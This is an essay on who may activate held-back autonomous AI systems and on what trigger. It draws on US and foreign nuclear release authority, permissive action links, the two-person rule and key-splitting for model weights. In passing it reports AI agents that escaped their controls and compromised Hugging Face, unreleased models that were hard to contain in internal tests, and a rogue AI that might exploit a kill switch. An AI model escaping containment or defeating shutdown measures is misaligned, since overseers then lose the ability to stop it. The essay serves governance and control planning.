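# Who May Activate Held-Back Autonomous AI Systems, and When

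## What a held-back autonomous AI system is and what activating it means

A held-back autonomous AI system is one that can act on its own and that a government or company has built, or could assemble quickly, but keeps out of some or all use. Activation means putting the system to wider or more independent use. Activation authority is the recognised power to order this, and the trigger is the event, measurement or judgment that permits or requires it. A government might keep a system in reserve in case another party's autonomous AI attacks its networks. A company might hold one back because it does not yet trust the system enough to sell it. In both cases, someone has to decide when to activate the system, on what evidence and for how long.

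### Models, agents and weights

Most people know AI as a model that answers a request and then waits for the next one. An agent takes a goal and keeps working toward it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes an agent as splitting the goal into subtasks and carrying out each one without direct human intervention. If asked to find and fix the weak points in a company's network, a model that only answers requests returns advice, while an agent scans the machines, picks one, writes a repair, installs it, checks whether the repair worked and chooses what to do next. It does this through software that lets it act on its surroundings, for instance by fetching a web page or clicking a button. Such software is usually called a tool, according to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

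The border between the two is blurry. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent". Researchers use the term for systems that call a tool, systems that pursue a long objective alone and systems that adapt their behaviour over time. OpenAI speaks of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions, one of which is autonomy. This makes it hard to say when a system has been activated, because a holder can give it longer tasks, then more tools, then fewer points at which a person must approve the next step, without anyone ever doing something that looks like switching it on.

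Both kinds of system are built on model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, also counts the prompts and searchable databases around a model as part of the system, because they strongly influence what it can do. So a system in reserve may be only weights on a disk and some software that engineers have yet to connect. A company that owns a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) that is good at breaking into computers already has most of a cyber weapon, even if it never set out to build one.

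### Holding a capability in reserve

The argument for holding a defensive AI in reserve is that it could respond to an autonomous attack without the risks of running all the time. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, compared three last-resort responses to a rogue AI that had spread around the world: nuclear detonations in space to wreck electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI. The first two would do enormous damage to the society they were meant to save. Vermeer thought the third relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. One version, "hunter/killer AI", would spread to the machines the rogue AI had reached and remove it. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on stolen machines.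 The holder could leave it switched off until it was needed, which would avoid accidents on live networks and the chance of losing control of it in peacetime. There is precedent for holding weapons back in this way, since the United States has developed a broad range of defence options that it chose not to deploy, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

The hard part is then the decision to activate the system. Somebody has to make it in a crisis, perhaps about a system that has never run outside a laboratory. Vermeer's requirements for a hunter/killer AI include beating an adaptive opponent and either staying under human control or sharing human aims. Vermeer suspected that these two requirements may be incompatible, since a constrained system could lose to an unconstrained one. The advantage in computing power might or might not make up for the constraints.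 If it doesn't, the person giving the order is deciding how much control to give up.

Decision-makers may also have poor information. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need. The exercises are evidence of what officials would find hard, but weak evidence of how a real attack would unfold. Still, this finding fits Vermeer's conclusion that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis begins.

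### The activation ladder

It is natural to talk about turning a system on as though it had one switch. There are at least five positions:

1. The system runs only in tests.
2. It does real work inside the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues define this internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to its developer.
3. It serves chosen outside users, such as a few vetted companies or a government agency.
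4. Anybody can use it, either through the developer's servers or because the developer has published the weights.
5. It acts against an opponent and chooses its own steps.

"Held back" is therefore always relative to a rung. A model that no customer can buy may be in daily use on the second rung, and its users there may have a less restricted version than any customer will ever get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code or to start training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models. So the ladder combines how many people can reach a system with how freely it acts, and a system can rank high on one and low on the other, as when a chatbot open to the whole public can only answer questions.

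A system does not have to move through the stages one at a time. An emergency defender might go from the first to the fifth in minutes, skipping the stages in which ordinary use would have exposed its faults. Some steps also cannot be reversed. A company can close an account on its own servers, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone who has copied them can keep running the model.

A system can even become fully active without an order. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Rules about who may order activation would not have prevented that incident, because it was a failure of containment. Any scheme for held-back systems needs both activation rules and containment.

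### Ordering, forbidding and stopping

There are three powers over a held-back system: the power to order its activation, the power to forbid activation even when someone who could otherwise order it wants to, and the power to stop the system once it is running. Different people can hold these powers. A regulator that can forbid a release may have no authority to order a counterattack, and an engineer who can shut down a data centre may have no say in what runs there.

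With company models, one organisation usually starts with all three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. That passing phrase separates developers that use their own power to forbid from those subject to someone else's. Anthropic uses its own with its new 14-day wait before a frontier model may help with research on more capable ones.

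Unlike the other two powers, the power to stop has to be built beforehand, because a law cannot create it. A company can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many computers and, as Axios put it, there is "no single plug to pull". After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI overhauled its response system, and it is aiming for shutdown procedures that are fully autonomous in severe cases. That would give a machine part of the power to stop, presumably because people would be too slow.

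The ability to stop a defensive system can also make it easier to defeat. Vermeer considered several tools, including a self-copying program that would deprive a rogue AI of computing power. Ideally the program would contain a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it, and Vermeer was prepared to treat the switch as optional in a desperate case. Without the switch, a president could have the legal authority to call off the program but no way to do it.

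### Always and never

Any arrangement of these powers has to trade off two errors: turning the system on when it should stay off (wrongful activation) and leaving it off when the holder needs it (failed activation).

Nuclear planners have argued about a similar problem for more than 70 years. Peter Feaver, who studies civil–military relations at Duke University, called it the always/never dilemma in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), his testimony to the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee. "Always" means that a country must be able to use its weapons even after a devastating attack, because an enemy that believes a first strike could make them useless has a strong reason to strike first, and early. "Never" means no accidental or unauthorised use, because a single detonation might set off an escalation that threatens civilisation.

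Measures that help with one half tend to hurt the other. Predelegation, for example, gives subordinates permission in advance to act without a fresh order if stated conditions hold. It can frustrate an enemy's plan for a disarming first strike, but it also raises the risk that someone uses a weapon without authority, or in confusion during a battle. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states which delegate early in a crisis make escalation to nuclear war more likely. Tighter control has a drawback that Feaver described as a "paradox of control": the more that senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason those subordinates have to invent workarounds, which the commanders may not know about. Feaver saw no single best solution. The right balance changes with technology and the international situation, so it needs continual adjustment.

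The dilemma also applies to AI, with two changes. First, wrongful activation includes more than the accidents and unauthorised use covered by Feaver's "never". A leader with full authority can order activation on a false alarm, even when every lock and code works as designed. Second, "always" is harder to define. A working warhead does the one thing its designers built it to do, but a working agent chooses its own steps, so it can start when ordered and still produce a result nobody ordered.

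### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for help with AI. These works repeatedly cite the same differences: AI is software and hard to inspect, it develops very fast, private companies lead where states once did, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. The release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Hatz still defends the comparison because it supplies concepts and cautionary tales, which don't require the two technologies to be alike. That defense seems right for a concept like always/never, but it gives much less support for copying a nuclear procedure.

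An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds two differences between nuclear weapons and AI that affect activation. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb, British and American aircraft fitted with paper filters collected the radioactive traces. Nothing comparable will reveal when a rival's AI crosses a dangerous threshold, so a trigger based on the rival's progress would rely on guesswork. The essay also notes that nuclear security is about controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while an advanced AI may itself need controlling.

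The biggest difference between a held-back AI system and a bomb in storage is that the AI system may already be in active use, while the bomb does nothing.

Stix and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that the most advanced systems would run first inside the companies that made them, and that some might only ever be used there. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that staff at the leading companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release them.

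The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the internal tests, but some of what these models do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematics problems. Mills reported that unreleased models were also behind the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to how it uses its own models.

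If Anthropic is right, the most reassuring argument for a reserve fails, because it assumes the system is harmless until somebody activates it. A company with a model on the second rung is deciding how much further to go with a system that is already running and may have written some of the code around it. A government that might want to forbid the next step first has to find out that there is one. Kwon and Casper observe that a public release brings user reports, outside research and press coverage. Regulators have none of these for internal use, and mostly learn what companies choose to tell them.

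Some laws cover AI systems that companies use internally. When Kwon and Casper surveyed them in January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both covered internal use and required quarterly summaries of it, though neither defined key terms such as "extensively". The European Union's AI Act appeared to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exemption for pure research. A proposed US federal law could be enforced only once a company released a system externally. These laws mainly require companies to assess and report risks. No law or published scheme appears to govern standby activation specifically, by stating who may activate a held-back system, what may trigger the activation and who may veto it. Anyone who wants to write such rules has to work from older precedents, especially nuclear command, and from what companies and governments did in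 2026.

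## Who may give the order: lessons from nuclear release authority

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of governments building something they hope never to use and then having to decide who may use it. Release authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, it belongs to the president alone. Other nuclear states have made different choices, at least on paper, and American legislators and scholars have proposed alternatives for more than fifty years.

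### How the president came to hold sole authority

According to the historian Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, President Harry Truman never gave a positive order to bomb Hiroshima (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). Truman first heard about the atomic bomb project in April 1945, after Franklin Roosevelt's death. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the memo that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, wrote for an early briefing. Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb against Japan.

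Groves also drafted the order in July. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, approved it. On 31 July Stimson wrote to Truman that he had learned only the day before that the bomb might fall as early as 1 August. Truman could have stopped the attack but chose not to. Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

Under the July order, the air force was to bomb one of four named cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more bombs as soon as the project staff had them ready. The order had no end date and no limit on the number of further bombs, so nobody had to decide again before the attack on Nagasaki on 9 August. Wellerstein thinks it is unclear whether Truman knew that a second bomb would follow so soon.

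The next day Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied by hand that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Japan had just offered to surrender, and Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Sole presidential authority therefore began as a way to restrain use of the bomb. Bombs had no locks yet, and in 1948 Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required".

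The legal basis for the president's authority is weaker than this history might suggest. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as Wellerstein points out, covered the transfer of weapons from civilian to military hands and did not mention their use, although Truman claimed that year that by law only the president could authorise use of the bomb. The Congressional Research Service treats the authority as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that he could see no logical reason why the president should have the decision, and that "History had given him this power."

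The reason for the rule reversed once the Soviet Union could strike with little warning, and speed became the main argument for a single decider. The Defense Department reaffirmed sole authority in November 2024, so the rule is still in force even though Truman made it for a different purpose. Anyone who wants to borrow it for AI has to choose between the two purposes, because Truman's calls for someone who is hard to persuade, while the Cold War purpose calls for someone who is easy to reach.

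### From warning to launch

In his Senate testimony, Feaver distinguished between cases in which the military wakes up the president and cases in which the president wakes up the military. American planners built the procedure for the first kind. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The steps are these:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once and send the data to command centres, including one at the Pentagon. Ground radars, which rely on a different physical principle, can pick up the missile about ten minutes after launch.
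2. Officers open an emergency conference and bring in steadily more senior people. In a massive surprise attack they would probably add the president immediately. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's top military officer) and the commander of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, can all give advice.
3. If the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the officer running the Pentagon centre opens a formal decision conference. A military aide carries a briefcase, the "football", with a book of options that lawyers have already reviewed. The president can choose one, ask for a new plan if there is time, or wait.
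4. The president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves who is speaking. It has no bearing on whether the order is lawful, and it does not unlock any weapon.
5. The Pentagon centre converts the order into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. This could take as little as one minute.
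6. Launch crews check the message against codes in their safes and turn their keys. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the crews receive the order and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall them.

Analysts estimate that all this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), the analyst Bruce Blair compared a president in that position to a conductor on a runaway train, and said the protocol could push the president into "retaliating" against a false alarm. However, the president doesn't have to launch before the missiles land, because many US submarines would survive an attack.

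None of the advisers has a veto. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Even insiders disagree about the defence secretary's role. A senior Pentagon official testified in 2017 that the chain of command runs through the secretary. William Perry, a former secretary, maintains that the order can bypass the secretary, who in any case has no authority to stop it. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares all nine nuclear-armed states, sets out both accounts and concludes that the secretary may object to the order but cannot block it.

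Refusing an order is different from vetoing it. Military law obliges officers to disobey an unlawful order, but very few would know enough to recognise one. The senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would, but a crew in an underground bunker knows only that the codes match. One crew's refusal might not prevent a launch anyway, because five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles and two crews are enough to launch.

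Experts disagree about how much protection this check offers. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an order out of the blue would make him stop and ask what was happening. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Senior officials have twice improvised their own checks. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to come to him or the secretary of state if Richard Nixon ordered a launch, and after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 Milley asked officers in the command system to call him about any nuclear order. Neither man had the power to require this. Knight-Boyle considers a launch on a random day very unlikely and worries more about a president who acts erratically during a war, when lawyers can defend far more orders as legal.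 Wellerstein argues that anyone reassured by an informal veto has to explain why nobody makes it formal.

Any reassurance in the nuclear case comes from the number of people involved. Feaver told the Senate that a president who wanted to start a nuclear war would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process. Activating a held-back AI system may not require as many people. A few engineers with access to the right servers could do it, so the procedure has to include the questions Kehler would ask, from the beginning.

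### How other states divide the power

Britain's system is the closest to the American model. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch. Lewis and Tertrais report that some historians believed the chief of the defence staff also had to supply a code, but that former officials vigorously deny this. Britain stands out for how it prepares for the loss of its prime minister. Each new prime minister writes four letters, one for the commander of each missile submarine, to guide the crew if they can no longer reach any government. In the past, officials have offered prime ministers options that include retaliating, not retaliating, letting the commander decide and joining an ally's command. The prime minister may also appoint up to three secret deputies with authority to order a launch.

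The letters solve the problem of a missing decision-maker because their writer decides in peacetime, with time to think but no knowledge of the war in which a commander will open them. That is tolerable when the choice is as simple as whether to fire. An agent chooses its own steps, so someone writing a letter about one would have to foresee much more.

India and Pakistan each have a command authority, but as of 2019 Wellerstein placed the power to order nuclear use with the prime minister, who heads the relevant body in each country. Wellerstein found it unclear how orders would then be transmitted. In Pakistan, the power had moved from the president to the prime minister in 2010. A committee in which one member decides may improve the advice that member receives without adding a check on the decision.

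Russia is the best-known candidate for real power-sharing. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are each thought to have a *Cheget*, a briefcase for sending an authorisation. Wellerstein describes a system in which any two of the three would be enough, though he says nobody outside knows whether the president must be one of them. Lewis and Tertrais are more cautious. They note that Russian doctrine gives the decision to the president, while one authoritative account has the three men preparing the authorisation together. The other two may only validate the president's order, or they may be able to prevent it. Lewis and Tertrais are also unsure whether the chief of the General Staff has a briefcase. Given this uncertainty, Russia is weak evidence that a two-of-three rule works, though the design is still useful to consider.

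China and Israel differ on whether the two officials who must agree to an order have to be different people. China's system, as Wellerstein understands it, requires the heads of two committees to agree, and the same person heads both. Israel reportedly requires the prime minister and the defence minister to agree. When the prime minister is also the defence minister, as has often happened, another minister takes the second role. In France, the head of the president's military staff reportedly authenticates the order with his own code, and a security chain separate from the forces that would carry out the strike verifies every decision to use the weapons.

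### Proposals for a second voice

Reformers in the United States mostly do not try to change the president's authority to order nuclear retaliation. The Congressional Research Service notes that people on all sides accept that the president has no time to ask Congress or anyone else for approval if missiles are on their way. The debate is about first use, where the president chooses the timing.

The most demanding proposal would require a president to get congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill to this effect in January 2025. There is a strong argument that the president must already ask Congress before using nuclear weapons to pre-empt a threat that is not yet imminent, according to a legal analysis from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Wellerstein suspects that nobody behind such bills expects Congress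 ever to approve a strike, which would make them in effect a ban on first use. He also cites the opposite objection, that members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president.

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, would keep the decision inside the executive branch. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Neither requirement would apply under enemy attack. Betts and Waxman say this would secure the president's power as well as limit it. Officers might disobey a strange order even if it is sound, and certification would settle their doubts. Without certification, they would have firm legal ground for refusing. The scheme would also catch a false order from a hacker or a rogue aide.

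A third proposal, by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, would require two other people to agree to the order, usually the vice president and the House speaker, since they are first in line to replace the president. If the president could not reach them in a reasonable time, the decision would revert to the president alone.

Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that it should not. One person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress. An adversary who expects deadlock in Washington may doubt that the United States would fight, and allies who depend on American protection may consider acquiring their own nuclear weapons. Whitlark would prefer that officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime and that leaders practise these decisions before they face one. Knight-Boyle adds the problem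 of decapitation. If a launch required a second official's consent, the country might be unable to respond when that official was dead, out of reach or opposed. An official whom the president appointed is also a doubtful check on the president.

The objection that requiring a second person's consent causes delay seems weak against proposals that exempt retaliation, because a president considering a first strike usually has time to consult someone. Deterrence is a more serious worry, because the threat to strike first is part of what the United States offers its allies. The president's power to appoint and dismiss cabinet members counts against giving one of them a veto. This objection is much weaker for the vice president or the speaker, whom the president cannot dismiss.

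The exemption for when the country is under attack is the weakest part. Knight-Boyle asks who would decide that an enemy attack was under way, and foresees a legal dispute in the middle of a crisis. Wellerstein gives the example of a single missile from a small hostile state that breaks up in flight. It is unclear whether that would free the president from every check. The problem is worse with AI, because satellites can detect a missile launch, whereas participants in RAND's exercises struggled to establish who or what was behind a cyberattack. If activation needs a second approver except during an attack, and nobody can say for certain whether one is under way, the exception could be used so often that the requirement has little effect.

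Knight-Boyle suggests that sole authority may be the best arrangement available, and regards this as an argument against having the weapons. In a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority, though a poll like this doesn't show which alternative they would accept. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher thinks limits on a first strike are possible in principle, but that the current bills are unlikely to pass because they have few supporters.

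Promises to consult have not guaranteed allies a say in the use of nuclear weapons. Britain pressed for a say over American weapons from 1950 onwards, but successive presidents agreed only to wording with an escape clause. Under the NATO guidelines of 1962, for example, the United States and Britain intended to consult their allies "if time permits".

### What an extra approver buys

Invented numbers can illustrate the stakes of choosing between one approver and several. Suppose each official has a 0.01 probability of approving activation when the system should stay off, and a 0.05 probability of being absent or refusing when it is needed. Suppose also that one official's error does not change the probability of another's.

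With one official, the chance of wrongful activation is 0.01 and the chance of failed activation is 0.05. If two officials must agree, a wrongful activation requires both to be wrong, so its probability falls a hundredfold to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But the system also stays off if either official fails to approve a needed activation, so the chance of failed activation nearly doubles to 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975.

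Requiring approval from any two of three officials makes both wrongful and failed activation less likely than relying on a single official. Wrongful activation requires at least two mistaken approvals, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Activation fails if at least two officials are missing or mistaken, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.007.

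A fallback like the one Gronlund and colleagues propose falls in between. Suppose that absence accounts for 0.04 of the 0.05 and wrongful refusal for the other 0.01, and that the first official decides alone whenever a single second official is absent. The probability of wrongful activation is then 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.0005, and the probability of failed activation is about 0.06.

| Who must agree | Wrongful activation | Failed activation | Wrongful activation with a shared briefing |
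|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.0975 | 0.005 |
| Two of two, with fallback to one | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The last column drops the assumption that officials err independently, since in a crisis they usually sit in the same conference and hear the same briefing. Suppose half of each person's wrongful approvals come from a false briefing that convinces everybody. The probability of a wrongful activation from this cause alone is 0.005, however many people have to agree. A second approver then halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold, and the differences between the designs almost disappear.

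Officials share more than briefings. Wellerstein notes that small groups are prone to groupthink and that members of large groups may each leave the responsibility to someone else. The figures for failed activation are also too optimistic, because an attack that cuts off one official may cut off the others, and a clever attacker would aim to do that.

AI can make the shared briefing worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, warns that errors can spread between connected AI tools, that people under stress tend to trust machines too much, and that leaders may not even know AI has shaped the information they see. Two officials who read summaries from the same model are relying on a single source. If that model is the held-back system or a close relative of it, the officials are relying on it for the case for activating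 the system.

Missile warning analysts compare satellite data with radar data because the two systems are unlikely to fail in the same way. The people approving an AI activation could also use separate sources of evidence. One might rely on raw logs from the networks under attack, and another on an agency that uses different tools and has not seen the first approver's conclusion. This would take longer, but it would do more good than adding a third approver who relies on the same evidence as the others.

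### What an AI activation order would have to specify

An Emergency Action Message can be short because planners have spent years choosing the targets and the weapons. An equally short order to "activate the system" would leave almost everything undecided, so a usable order needs at least four parts.

The order should identify the exact system, including the version of the weights, the software and tools around them, and whether the usual safety restrictions are on. Two copies of the same model can be very different systems if only one has permission to change other people's computers.

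The task should be narrow enough for an outsider to tell when the system has finished it, such as "remove this program from these machines" rather than "defeat the attacker."

Limits should cover which networks the system may enter, how much computing power it may use, and whether it may copy itself or start other agents. Written limits bind the people who run the system, but constraining the system itself requires technical controls, much as electronic locks and the two-person rule back up a president's authority over warheads.

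Each authorization should last only a short time, and the system should stop when the authorization expires unless the approvers decide to renew it. The order of July 1945 had no end date and allowed more atomic bombs to be dropped as they became ready, without a new decision. Requiring a legislature to renew emergency powers would not be enough on its own, because an agent can do a great deal of damage before a parliament meets.

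Who should approve an activation depends on its stage. Moving a model from tests to real work inside its developer is less urgent than responding to an incoming missile. A week's delay costs money and may lose the developer its lead over competitors, so a high rate of failed activation is acceptable and requiring approval from both of two people is sensible. The second approver should be someone the first cannot dismiss, and the contrast between China and Israel suggests that the rules should cover what happens when one person comes to hold both posts.

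Certification in the style of Betts and Waxman is well suited to release to chosen outside users. One official would confirm that the system is the one the developer tested, and another would confirm that the use is lawful. Staff who received an order without both certificates would have grounds to refuse it. Publishing a model's weights should require the slowest procedure, possibly including a regulator's consent. A developer cannot recall published weights, just as a submarine cannot recall a missile, and publication is rarely the only way to resolve an emergency.

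The case for letting one person decide quickly is strong only for action against an opponent, and only for some of those actions. A holder cleaning up its own networks could leave the decision to one duty officer, since most of the damage from a mistake would fall on the holder. If the system will enter computers that belong to others, it is better to require approval from two of three people, with separate evidence for each approver and an authorization that expires within hours. If nobody has attacked yet, the situation resembles first use, and the holder has time for legal certification and, where the action could start a war, a vote of the legislature. Giving subordinates standing permission or launching on warning would be faster than any of these procedures, but both bring dangers of their own.

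Every approver would also have to know the system before the emergency, because approval from someone who first hears of it during an attack adds little. This is hard to arrange when the holder keeps the system secret. Truman had been president for less than two weeks when Groves and Stimson briefed him on the atomic bomb, and by then the aircrews who would drop it were about to leave for their base overseas.

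## Locks, custody and systems that act without an order

Legal authority over a weapon means little unless the person who has it also controls the weapon. In the 1940s anyone who physically held an atomic bomb could set it off, so Truman protected the president's authority by keeping the bombs away from the armed forces. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put them in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members the president appointed. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted the military to have the bombs. Truman heard both sides and refused. Knight-Boyle quotes him as saying it was "no time to be juggling an atom bomb around".

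Civilian custody worked while the arsenal was small and war plans allowed weeks to prepare. The United States had 13 bombs in 1947, and in the late 1940s its bomber force expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 the time needed had fallen to two hours, which left little time to collect weapons from a civilian agency. The bombs moved to air bases, many of them in allied countries.

### From a sentry to a code

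In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured NATO bases with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. *Harold M. Agnew* (Garwin, 2015) reports that they were appalled to find German-piloted fighters in Germany standing ready for take-off with American nuclear bombs on board. The United States formally controlled the bombs, but if a pilot decided to start a private war, the only obstacle was one American soldier with an automatic rifle at the end of the runway.

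Agnew and Donald Cotter of Sandia, which did much of the engineering around the warhead, proposed a device that would keep a bomb from working until someone entered a code. They called it a "preventive action link". The military disliked the idea and especially the name, so the device became the permissive action link, or PAL. Garwin, who helped win White House approval for the device, recalls that one Air Force commander accepted it after realising that locked weapons could be deployed in more places.

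Sandia also worried about people with legitimate access. In October 1961 its safety staff recommended coded controls and a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which published the declassified report, engineers later built the two-person idea into bombers with a separate cockpit switch that required a second crew member to confirm the intent to release a bomb.

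Kennedy doubted whether the arrangements with allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, and stopped sending them more weapons until plans for locks were under way. The president's order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), committed the government to installing locks on all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for American forces. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

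1. Stop a single disturbed person from setting off a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirement of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop a lone individual and would deter troops. Protection against seizure would need more research, including on how to make the weapon destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

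A permissive action link (PAL) blocks a part of the weapon that has to work before it can explode. A headquarters keeps the code and sends it with the order to fire. In the version Garwin describes, the pilot entered four digits (later six) on the way to the target. After too many wrong attempts, the weapon permanently disabled itself and had to go back for remanufacture. Some bombs had a cruder stopgap, a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug.

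Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, headquarters could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready to use, and as weakly controlled, as it had been before locks. So even with a PAL installed, who could use the bomb depended on who knew the code.

### The forces that did without

The strongest objection to locks was that a crew might never receive the code and so be unable to fire. This mattered most to the Navy, whose submarines are hard to reach. William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, wrote that the Navy had long insisted that its weapons have a removable part, which the local commander kept until it was time to fire. On missile submarines even this was "intolerable" because it reduced readiness. According to Knight-Boyle, the last technical step came in 1997, when the Defense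 Department finished fitting coded controls to all submarine missiles. Until then, crews that had lost contact with the government still had some capability to launch.

The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) also put off a decision on locks for land-based missiles until a feasibility study was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. He thought the Air Force cared more about preventing a late launch than an unauthorised one. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military had flatly denied to Congress that a code of eight zeros was ever used to enable the missile.

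Blair (2015) cited the Air Force's own documents in reply. A 1973 manual required crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977 describes a programme to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them and sending it only with a launch order.

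The documents support Blair's account. Whether switches left at zero count as a code is debatable, but the 1977 history settles the more important point, that the code was in the launch centres, because there would otherwise have been no reason to remove it. The command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so the command planned to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That weakened the two-person rule and made a real lock necessary. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the rule.

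An overseer of a held-back AI system has to find out who can unlock it today without asking anyone, as well as whether it is locked. Before 1977, Minuteman sites had a panel with eight code switches, but the crew knew the code. A visitor who saw the switches would have assumed otherwise, and an overseer who only asks a company whether its model is locked could easily make the same mistake.

### Locking a file

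The file of model weights is the closest AI equivalent to the warhead. Engineers can encrypt the file and divide the key among several people, so that no one person can run the model or take it away.

A standard method enforces the two-of-three rule mathematically. Suppose the key is the number 7. A line on a graph crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 with every step to the right. Each of three officials receives one point on the line: 10 at the first step, 13 at the second and 16 at the third. Someone who knows only one point learns nothing useful about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Any two officials can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

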